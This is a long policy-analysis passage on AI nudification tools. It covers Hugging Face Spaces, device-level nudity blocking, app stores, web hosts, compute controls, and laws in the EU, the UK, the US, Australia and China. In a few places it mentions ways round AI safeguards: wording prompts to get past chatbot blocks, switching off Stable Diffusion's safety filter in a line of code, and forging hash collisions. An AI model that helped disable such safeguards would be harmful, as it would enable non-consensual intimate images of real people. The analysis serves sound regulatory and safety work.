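About three in five requests therefore sought to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture, and 95 percent of the people in those pictures were women. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognisable public figure. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were real people rather than AI-generated.

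Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because, unlike some developers, they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. The argument is reasonable for apps that promise nudity, but it does not make 73 percent a minimum for image editing on Hugging Face in general. To protect users' privacy, the team recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so it can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. One person who kept getting an error message might have reworded the same request twenty times. People who want to remove a background can also use almost any mainstream tool, while people ChatGPT has refused have more reason to try an unknown app. The sample is good evidence that many people bring sexual requests to these tools, but weaker evidence of what share of all use those requests make up.

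The report prompted Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, to write to Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after its publication. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as able to make intimate images without consent, how many it had removed, and how a person could tell the company that someone had used one of its tools on her picture (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hassan asked for answers by 20 August.

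The letter also repeats what Hugging Face had told Wired. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. But it said filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform would be technically impossible.

A single filter would be hard to apply to every app on Hugging Face. The site had 1.5 million of these apps, called Spaces, in July 2026, and developers can build them in any way. The filter would have to recognise which part of each program holds the request and which holds the picture. But the company could instead require a safety check in any app that edits photographs of people, or refuse to run an app that fails a test.

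AI Forensics has tried the second approach. A 5 August update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether an app can generate non-consensual intimate images. When AI Forensics ran the prototype on Hugging Face's Spaces, it automatically identified apps that could. A test like this uses the app as a user would, so it doesn't depend on how the developer wrote the program. Hugging Face could run the test before an app appears in search results, but would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the app. Otherwise, a developer could pass with one model and then switch to another.

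## Can devices, app stores and web services do the controlling?

Someone who uses a phone app to undress a person in a photograph relies on several companies besides the site that supplied the model. Apple or Google made the phone's operating system and approved the app for its store, a web company often carries the app's traffic, and a data centre does the computing. Any of them can refuse. Phone makers are best placed to control these images because they are few and their software can check a picture before it is encrypted or sent, but current plans use that ability only to protect children. App stores and web companies can quickly cut off a particular nudifier app, though similar ones usually remain available. None of these companies has much control over an adult who runs an open model on his own computer.

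### Two ways to check a picture on a phone

A phone can match each picture against a list of known images, as platforms do with uploads, or run a small classifier that estimates whether the picture shows something such as nudity. Matching misses new pictures, including generated ones. A classifier can catch them, but it uses only their appearance, so it can't determine whether the person shown consented to them.

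In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known CSAM in photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage. Before uploading a photo, an iPhone would compute the photo's hash, compare it with hashes of known CSAM from child-safety organisations, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple would be able to open the results only after an account had collected about 30 matches, and an employee would then look at the pictures before the company reported anyone.

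The threshold protected users from chance errors. Suppose the system wrongly matched one innocent photo in a million, and a user uploaded 100,000 photos. The expected number of false matches would be 0.1, and the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent. If the errors were independent, the chance of exactly 30 would be

e^−0.1 × 0.1^30 / 30! ≈ 3 × 10^−63

which is effectively zero. A threshold gives less protection against deliberate forgery. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

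The list caused more concern. A hash does not show whether it came from an abuse image or a protest poster, so critics feared that governments would order Apple to add other material. Apple promised to refuse, but it paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Its head of user privacy later wrote that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Even if Apple had launched the system, it would have missed newly generated images and any picture not uploaded to iCloud.

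### Warnings and built-in blocking

Apple kept a classifier that it had announced alongside the matching system. It checks pictures on a child's phone, blurs nude ones and shows a warning, without reporting anything to Apple. Google offers similar warnings in its messaging app.

In 2026 Apple introduced age checks for British iPhone users and turned on its protections by default for anyone it had not verified as over 18. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* reports that in June the nudity detection did not cover the camera, other companies' messaging apps or search, so a child could still take, view and save nude pictures.

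HarmBlock, made by the British company SafeToNet, is software that covers the whole phone. It blocks nude pictures and livestreams as they appear and stops the camera from capturing them. The Finnish manufacturer HMD has sold a phone with HarmBlock built in since August 2025. Such a phone protects only children whose parents choose to buy it, and the British government wants the same protection on every child's device.

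### Britain's plan for every phone

In March 2026 Lord Nash, a member of the House of Lords, proposed making such software compulsory on smartphones and tablets supplied in the UK. He argued that platforms can remove material only after someone, often a child, has seen it, and that people watch livestreamed abuse as it happens (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). On 8 June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's devices. He threatened legislation with fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives.

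Both companies offered changes to their operating systems, including some blocking instead of blurring. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary called these offers a step in the right direction but too small for the problem, and promised a law. The next day her department, DCMS, published *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), which gives the law's three principles. The block must cover the whole device, including the camera and other companies' apps. It must be on by default. Only adults who prove their age may take, view or send nude images.

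The government will also require apps to prevent nudity if children use them, but it may drop the law if the companies solve the problem themselves. Officials had been told to start drafting, but Nandy gave no timetable (Figueiredo, *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works*, 2026). In October, parliamentarians were still pressing Apple and Google to act (NSPCC, *MPs demand action from Big Tech*, 2026).

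The plan is mainly about pictures that children take of themselves, often under pressure. Nandy told Parliament that children had made 91 percent of abuse images themselves. But her department describes the figure as the share of the IWF's 2024 reports that contained any such material, so the share of images could be much lower. The threat is still growing, with reports of sexual extortion to the takedown service Report Remove rising from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025.

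If a whole-device block covered every app, it would also apply to generated pictures, so a 15-year-old who used a nudifier on his phone to make a fake nude of a classmate could not see the result. This could matter a good deal, since Kamachee's team expects many people who make fake nudes to be teenagers with little technical skill. But most of the requests Fontana's team found on X were for more revealing clothes or a particular costume, and a nudity detector would probably not block a picture of someone in a bikini. The teenager could also use a laptop, since the government's plan is for phones and tablets. An adult could turn the block off by proving his age.

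### Objections to checks on the device

Privacy experts warn that Britain's plan amounts to scanning people's devices, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*. The government replies that the phone should simply block the picture, and that companies must not threaten privacy or collect data. Apple's 2021 proposal, by contrast, was meant to report users. But the absence of reporting in the British plan is a software choice, and a later update could add it.

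A compulsory nudity detector would expand what a government can plausibly ask for. Defenders could point out that it adds little to Apple's and Google's technical power, since they can already change almost anything on a phone through an update. But Apple could resist wider scanning in 2021 partly because it had not yet built the system. Once the law puts a detector on every phone, a minister who wants it to look for something else is asking for a smaller change.

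The IWF (2026) wants encrypted messaging services to check pictures for CSAM before encrypting them, a method it calls upload prevention. It argues that this preserves privacy and that some encrypted services already do it. Messages stay unreadable in transit, but software examines the pictures first, which many users of an encrypted service would not expect. How much this matters depends on whether the result of the check leaves the phone. The IWF also fears that age limits on ordinary platforms will push children towards encrypted services.

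Nudity detectors will make mistakes, and a system that acts on each picture lacks a safeguard like Apple's threshold of 30. If a detector wrongly blocked one harmless photo in a thousand, a teenager who took 5,000 photos a year would lose five. Richard Pursey, SafeToNet's chairman, calls HarmBlock proven. Muir, in *The evangelicals who want to control kids’ mobile phones*, objects that nobody has properly tested the technology and questions who is behind it. Pursey is describing his own company's product, so independent tests should come before a law that puts such software on millions of phones.

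The case for accepting these drawbacks is that a block on the device can stop the picture from being made, whereas a platform can act only afterwards. Ngaire Alexander, who runs the IWF's hotline, describes in *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* how offenders anywhere in the world persuade children to film themselves at home, and how one picture can lead to escalating abuse. The National Crime Agency also supports device controls, though it still wants platforms to restrict the features that offenders use to reach children.

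### Age signals

An operating system can also give apps its user's age group, so that each app does not have to work it out. Several American states have passed laws on this. Utah passed one in March 2025 and Texas followed, both requiring app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was to take effect, comparing it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed.

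California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which passed in October 2025 and applies from January 2027, requires less. The person who sets up a device enters the user's age or date of birth, and the operating system gives apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The person does not have to show an identity document.

An age signal from a device or app store would help model providers that want different rules for minors, because it could replace unreliable age estimates like OpenAI's. It would be wrong, though, if a parent mistyped the age or a family shared a tablet. Operators of nudifiers that sell to anyone have no reason to respect the signal, and when someone runs a model at home, there is no operator to receive it.

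### The open home computer

Apple and Google are well placed to control what runs on phones because there are only two of them, they can see which apps people install, and they can refuse to allow an app. A child whose only device is a phone set up by a parent will find it hard to get around these controls, but anyone with an ordinary computer can do so easily by installing software that no company has approved.

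Microsoft and Apple could add a nudity classifier to the operating systems that most home computers run. But a determined user could install Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone may change, and remove any check it contained. The device would therefore not stop the man in the earlier example, who makes a fake nude of his former colleague at home. The British plan would not stop him even if it covered computers, because he could unlock his machine by proving he is an adult.

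### App stores and search engines

Apple and Google both prohibit apps of this kind. Google bans apps "that claim to undress people", while Apple relies on a broader rule against offensive or pornographic material. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group within the American non-profit Campaign for Accountability, tested how well the companies enforce these rules. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) gives the group's January count, and a second *TTP Report* (2026) covers its April searches for words such as "nudify" and "undress".

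| What TTP found | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| January: apps that could undress women | 47 | 55 |
| Removed or suspended afterwards | 24 or 28 | Several |
| April: apps that the searches returned | 46 | 49 |
| April: of those, apps that could undress women | 18 | 20 |
| Removed afterwards | 15 | 7 |

"Undress" here includes putting a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, as Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* explains. Press reports disagree on how many apps Apple removed in its first round. AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) attributes the figure of 28 to an Apple spokesperson, while Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) gives 24. The April figures for apps that passed the test come from Android Authority (2026), and the April removal figures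 come from IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

The two counts used different methods, so the fall from 47 to 18 on Apple's store does not measure progress. Many such apps were still available in April, after a round of removals in January. If all the apps the companies removed in April were among the 38 that could undress women, Apple deleted 83 percent of those on its store and Google 35 percent. Both companies acted after outsiders contacted them, which suggests that their own review was not thorough.

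In some cases the stores helped people find the apps. When TTP typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and the top ten results included several nudifiers. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps, and 31 of the apps TTP identified were rated suitable for minors. Apple and Google earn money from these advertisements and take a share of what users pay. The apps in the April report had brought in $122 million over their lifetimes, so under Kraakman's theory the stores had a reason not to look closely.

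The download totals, 705 million in January and 483 million in April, count everyone who ever installed the apps, many of which are general photo or video editors. They don't measure how many people used the apps to undress anyone.

An app's description may not reveal that the app can make fake nudes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 apps that swap faces in pictures, which are typically advertised as a way to make friends laugh. The researchers found that 109 could make fake nudes of real people, 16 refused only some attempts, and the other 30 passed. A reviewer who only reads the listing will miss this problem. A single test will also miss it if the model runs on the developer's server and the developer changes it after approval.

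Stores therefore need to keep testing what apps do. Even then, removing an app also blocks its other uses. During the scandal over Grok's sexual images, Apple threatened to remove the Grok app from its store but did not do so, AppleWorld.Today reported.

On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudifiers took effect, the European Commission sent formal requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission wants to know whether the four have assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

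The Commission considers app stores to be often the main way people reach these apps, and search engines to be another. If so, a developer would lose many customers if both stores removed its app. But the developer can run the same service as a website, which needs no store's approval and which people can find through a search engine.

Search engines can remove a site from their results, but some results may remain even after the site closes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that Google still returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site, nearly four months after authorities seized its domain. They want search engines to drop every result from a domain as soon as it is seized.

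### The firms behind a nudifier's website

A website needs a server. Most also use a service that speeds up delivery and absorbs attacks, and many let visitors sign in with an account they already have. In July 2025 Indicator analysed 85 nudifier sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of them, and that 54 used Google's sign-in system. The sites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. A few large American firms provided services to most of these sites, as payment firms did for Civitai.

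Web service companies see less of the harm than an app store does. Cloudflare handles traffic for a huge number of websites and would not normally examine a picture to judge whether the person in it consented. But it doesn't need to when a site advertises undressing on its front page. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require hosts, domain registrars (which sell web addresses), app stores and payment firms to check for such customers.

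Firms have a mixed record of withdrawing their services from nudifiers. Wired reported in August 2024 that 16 large undressing sites let visitors sign in through companies such as Google, Apple and Discord. After its reporters asked, Discord and Apple said they had cut off the developers. A site that loses one sign-in button can use another or ask for an email address, so the operator is slightly inconvenienced but loses few customers. A year later, Google's sign-in was on 54 sites, which suggests that firms were responding to individual complaints and not searching for nudifiers themselves.

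Advertising may be harder to replace. In early 2025 Alexios Mantzarlis, later a co-founder of Indicator, counted more than 8,000 advertisements for one nudifier on Meta's platforms in two weeks, and estimated that about 90 percent of its visitors came from Facebook or Instagram. Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the nudifier that June, alleging that it had kept evading Meta's checks after Meta removed the advertisements. As a distribution platform, Meta had control over a generator it did not own because the generator needed Meta's audience to find customers.

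The clearest success was the closure of MrDeepFakes, a forum whose main asset was its archive. It closed in May 2025 with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service and that the forum had lost data. A nudifier has much less to lose, because its operator can quickly put the same open model behind a new web address and then need only tell customers where it went. Nobody has measured how many of a nudifier's users follow it after a firm withdraws its service, so the lasting effect of such withdrawals is uncertain.

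### Control over computing power

All generation needs processors, so the companies that own them are another candidate for controlling it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys what companies and regulators could do when someone uses a model, and rates 20 mechanisms by how close each is to practical use.

| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology already in commercial use | 15 | Linking requests to an account, filtering output, limiting requests, suspending a customer's service |
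| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | A mathematical proof that a certain model produced an output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy that each request uses |

The ratings show only that the technology exists, not that it would control anyone who resists. Ansari also assessed each mechanism in 12 situations, combining three levels of skill with four roles, such as a user or the company that runs the model. Output filtering was adequate in two situations, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. No mechanism was adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Limits that a hosting company places around a model can survive retraining, unlike the safeguards inside it. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other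 two.

These findings apply best to large hosted services, because the evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These companies can already identify the account behind a request, and they often keep records. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days, although some business customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring model training.

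A person who rents a graphics processor and installs an open video model is harder to supervise. The rental company knows who is paying and can close the account, but it would have to look inside the rented machine to see what the customer generates. Researchers whom Ansari cites have proposed that companies renting out computing power verify their customers, as banks do. That idea suits a laboratory that books thousands of processors for months. Ansari points out that ordinary use consists of many small requests, often automated, and a person making a fake nude needs little computing power. A rule aimed at large customers would miss that person, and identity checks on every small customer would catch them only if someone later complained.

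Ansari did not rate personal hardware, and treats models that people run at home as a limit on what the 20 mechanisms can cover. Few companies make graphics cards, so they pass the first test, but they cannot see what a card draws. They could in theory build limits into the cards. In 2021 Nvidia, the largest manufacturer, sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had bypassed it completely. Mining involves a distinctive calculation, but a model performs essentially the same calculations for a fake nude as for a landscape, so a card could not use them to tell the two apart.

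## Which laws now reach the generator, and do they work?

Laws against fake nudes used to deal mainly with sharing them. The EU, Britain, China, Australia, South Korea and at least one American state have now written rules about making such pictures or supplying the tools. These rules work best on companies that have customers, staff or a reputation to protect in the country. They have had much less effect on nudifier sites. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on such tools took effect, nine of the ten most visited sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy.

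| Whom the law binds | Example | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution platforms | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours | Pictures that nobody posts |
| Companies that offer generators | EU ban in the AI Act; Minnesota's nudification law; China's 2023 measures | Do not offer tools that make the forbidden material, or prevent them from making it | Copies that people already run at home |
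| Model-hosting sites | Australia's industry standard | Set and enforce rules for uploaded models | Adult fake nudes |
| People who make or hold special tools | British offence on CSAM generators | Do not make, possess or supply them | General-purpose models |
| People who generate | Offences in England and Wales and in South Korea | Do not create fake intimate images of others | Anyone whose pictures never come to light |

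### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, regulates distribution. It criminalizes publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. An AI-made image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime, so the Act can apply to a blackmailer who has shown a fake only to the victim.

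Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms that mainly carry their users' posts to give people a way to report intimate images. Once the person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request identifying the picture, the platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. Britain's government announced its own 48-hour rule in February 2026, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

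A 48-hour limit is a great improvement on X's record in the 2024 audit of reported intimate images. But the limit applies only after someone requests removal, so it doesn't help a woman who doesn't know a picture exists. The Act also does little about image-generation tools. The platform duty would cover a picture Grok posts in a thread on X, but not one that someone makes in the Grok app and keeps, because there is no post to report.

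### What the EU has banned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, by adding two entries to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The first covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of these systems. The second does the same for systems that make CSAM, including realistic material that shows no real child.

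A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material, such as a nudifier. It also breaks the ban by offering a general system without adequate safeguards if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without any significant technical modification. This second rule applies to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the material, so someone who gets a nude picture by accident does not break it.

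The recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. They exclude partly nude pictures that show none of these. They also exclude cartoonish bodies, and edits such as a new background that expose no more than the original did.

This definition leaves out much of what happened on X. Most of the requests Fontana's team confirmed there were for more revealing clothes or a particular costume. A one-piece swimsuit or a leotard usually covers the listed body parts, so a generator that went no further would not break the ban. A narrow rule is easier for companies to follow and for the EU to defend as a limit on expression. The women in such pictures can still use national laws on privacy and the right to one's own image, which the Regulation leaves in place.

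### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

For general-purpose generators, compliance depends on which safeguards count as adequate. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before the guidance is final. Until then, the best guide is the EU legislators' explanation in recital 12.

The recital lists measures a provider could take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and outputs, restricting uses, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Large providers already do most of these things. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must account for predictable tricks that need no significant technical modification, such as cleverly worded prompts, and correct failures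 that it sees or that people report.

But both the ban and the recital also require safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood. In OpenAI's tests of its image generator, about one hostile sexual prompt in 200 still produced a forbidden picture. A court might well consider that low rate adequate for a filter, but with billions of images a week it could still mean many victims. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German news site Netzpolitik, that companies such as OpenAI and Google already block such prompts, but users can get around the blocks.

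Consent is harder to build into software, since a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture has agreed to it. A general provider can avoid the problem by refusing every nude of an identifiable person. A system meant for intimate pictures can't, so under recital 12, whoever distributes it should collect consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch had asked for a stricter rule, with a compulsory consent request whenever a tool depicts a real person (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*).

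### Open weights and hosting sites under the ban

The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but its list of prohibited practices still applies, so a developer that publishes weights must take precautions before release. After release, the European Union expects only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example. Developers therefore don't have to recall copies, which would be impossible.

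Köver explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This rule largely addresses AlgorithmWatch's earlier warning that making the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it.

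It also leaves unclear what counts as a significant technical modification. A hobbyist can switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by changing a line or two of code, and can load an adapter for sexual images with a click. If regulators count these steps as significant modifications, the developer of almost any open image model avoids liability. If they don't, few existing open image models could comply, because neither data filtering nor unlearning has reliably stopped people from teaching an image model a removed subject again.

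It is also unclear whether the ban covers model weights. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when combined with other parts, such as a user interface. A nudifier website is plainly a system, but a file of weights on its own may not be. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an analysis for a Swedish digital rights foundation, Alexandersson (2026) says it isn't obvious that the ban covers the distribution of weights as such. Yet he also concludes that anyone who trains a LoRA to undress people and uploads it is the provider of a prohibited system. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a LoRA is even less of a complete system than the model it modifies. Regulators may still treat a LoRA with only that use as equivalent to a nudifier, but they would have to persuade a court.

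Whether an undressing adapter is itself illegal matters to sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, because the ban has no special rule for them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores other people's files is not liable for illegal ones until it knows about them, and then it must act quickly. If the adapter is illegal, one well-founded complaint obliges the site to deal with it. Alexandersson thinks the ban could affect the sites in this way but says it is not yet clear how many models and adapters will disappear.

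### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudifier firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. The large providers, which already refuse most requests to nudify images, face the heaviest penalties.

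National regulators do most of the enforcing. Germany's is the Federal Network Agency, which Köver reports has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT and Grok, while a national authority generally supervises a website that uses someone else's open model to digitally undress people. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission.

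The DSA adds a second set of duties for platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Designating ChatGPT obliges OpenAI to assess every year the serious risks the service creates, including harm to children and gender-based violence, to reduce those risks, and to pay for an independent audit. Under the 2026 Regulation, the Commission starts from these assessments when it examines an AI system that is a very large service or is embedded in one.

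These duties suit a chatbot better than the DSA's moderation rules, because the DSA defines moderation as covering only material that users provide. A risk assessment concerns how the service works, so it can cover a reply that only one person reads. It is less clear how far a designation based on ChatGPT's search feature extends to its other functions, such as generating pictures or discussing self-harm.

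### Minnesota's broader law

Minnesota also passed a law against the tool itself, banning nudification technology. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Masnick, founder of the technology policy site Techdirt, has no sympathy for xAI or nudifiers but considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional.

He and others object to its breadth. Minnesota took its definition of intimate parts from its criminal code on sexual conduct, and that definition includes the groin and the inner thigh. The law also applies even if the person in the picture consented. On this reading, an app could break the law by showing a woman, at her own request, how she would look in a swimsuit.

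The same breadth has advantages over the EU's ban. It would cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January, and companies would not have to work out who consented. X's own rule of 14 January, which blocked edits that put any real person in revealing clothing, is similarly broad. But X is free to refuse lawful pictures, whereas an American legislature has to show that banning them is necessary.

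The court hasn't settled that question. xAI asked it to suspend the law during the case. To get such an order, a company normally has to show that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. American courts usually accept that even a brief loss of free speech is irreparable. But the judge found no irreparable harm because xAI had taken almost three months to sue, Masnick and Moody's site reported in September. Masnick thinks the judge missed the more important point. xAI remains subject to the law for now, but the decision gives little indication of whether the law will survive.

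### Britain's offences and its testers

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Lords debated in March 2026, would criminalise making, possessing or supplying a CSAM image generator, with a sentence of up to five years. The bill defines a generator as anything, including electronic information, that is made or adapted for creating such images. An adapter trained on photographs of a known victim is therefore a generator in its own right, which avoids the EU's difficulty over what counts as a system. Because the offence covers possession, a person commits it by keeping the file on a home computer, even if the police cannot show that he ever used it.

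This offence is so specific that it misses general models that can make CSAM without having been adapted for it. The government also said it would use the bill to criminalise supplying nudifiers. Both offences leave ordinary image generators to other laws.

The EU is moving in the same direction. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an association of 58 hotlines that take reports of abuse material, describes a provisional agreement reached in June on a revised directive that would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. Parliament and the member states still have to adopt it formally, and each country must then write it into its own law.

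Strict laws on CSAM also prevent companies such as OpenAI from testing whether their models can produce it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies such as the IWF to run such tests. The EU's ban also allows testing for compliance, but only where national law recognises a defence for people who handle the material legitimately.

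Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 for services where users see one another's content, for search engines and for pornography sites, so the Act may not cover a chatbot that talks privately with one user and doesn't search the web. During the Grok scandal, Ofcom could investigate pictures on X but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content.

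### Australia's rules for hosting sites

Australia has gone furthest in regulating model-hosting sites. An industry standard that took effect in December 2024 gives "model distribution platforms" their own category, alongside services that generate content. These platforms must prohibit the worst illegal material, chiefly CSAM and pro-terrorist content, in their terms of use and act when they learn of a violation. Companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

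The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has used the standard against Hugging Face. She warned the company that Australians were downloading some of its models to make CSAM. In November 2025 she announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms worldwide, so that account holders must now take steps to limit misuse of the models they upload. Hugging Face must enforce those terms if it learns of a breach.

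This is a success, because a regulator in a country of about 27 million people changed the largest model-hosting site's rules for all its users. But the change was to written rules, and seven months later AI Forensics found that 3 percent of the leading image and video apps on Hugging Face had code to check their output. The standard also covers a limited range of material, which generally excludes fake nudes of adults, so most of the requests AI Forensics recorded would fall outside it.

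### China's provider responsibility

China has the most direct rule. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, hold a provider responsible as the producer of the content its model generates. That responsibility applies from the start, whereas under a law like the DSA, a company that stores a user's post is responsible for it only after learning of it. A Chinese provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or suspend anyone who uses the service to break the law.

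The forbidden content goes far beyond fake nudes and includes political material that the government considers subversive. A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee (2024) turned the ban into a test. A provider writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. On the measure that Weidener's team used, a passing model would score at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Because the provider writes the questions, this score is easier to reach than it would be in an independent test.

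Few governments can enforce their rules as completely as China's. A service with influence over public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the authorities can block foreign services. Chinese models refuse many more politically sensitive questions in Chinese, which suggests that the rules change what models produce.

However, the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. They therefore put little pressure on Chinese companies to build safeguards into model weights that people download abroad. Alibaba has to control what its chatbot says in China, but it does not supervise the foreign hobbyists and nudifiers that run its open models.

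### The person who makes the picture

None of these duties on companies directly stops a man from making a fake nude of a former colleague on his own computer. The EU ban probably doesn't cover him either, because its ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Alexandersson argues that he would be in breach, because the ban covers use as well as supply, but also says that national criminal law will usually deal with private individuals.

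National laws disagree about whether making a picture is a crime. An EU directive of 2024 requires every member state to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only when someone makes them accessible to the public. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares several other countries:

| Place | Is making a fake intimate image of an adult an offence? | Maximum sentence |
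|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes, and so is asking someone else to make one | Only a magistrates' court can try it |
| South Korea | Yes | 7 years; 3 years for possessing, buying, saving or watching |
| Australia, federal law | Only as an aggravating factor when the person also transmits it | 7 years, against 6 for transmission alone |
| Victoria, Australia | Yes | 3 years |

The offence in England and Wales, created by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, does not require proof of motive. Prosecutors must show that the person acted intentionally, without the other person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. Earlier laws in some places required proof of intent to cause distress, which is hard to establish against a man who never meant his victim to find out.

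These are the only laws that apply directly to local generation, and they work after the fact. Alexandersson points out that the authorities won't be watching private hard drives. The police learn of a picture if its maker shares it, a victim reports it, or officers find it while investigating something else. The laws can still discourage people who fear being caught or who did not realise that making such a picture was wrong. Bailie's comparison covers the laws' provisions, and there are no good figures on how many people they deter.

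### The first day of the EU ban

The best early test of a ban on generators comes from Indicator. On the morning of 2 December 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were accessible in Germany and Italy. In October, before the ban took effect, the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU, about one in six of their more than 38 million visits worldwide.

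Indicator then gave all ten sites a photorealistic picture of a person. None rejected it for its content. Eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main concession to the law seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up that asked users to confirm they had consent.

The audit used an AI-generated picture because using a real person's photograph without consent would have been wrong. The picture showed no identifiable person, and the ban does not cover undressing somebody who doesn't exist, so the audit could not test whether the sites would refuse a photograph of a real woman who had not agreed. A site could in theory recognise an artificial face and let it through, but none of the ten showed any sign of checking.

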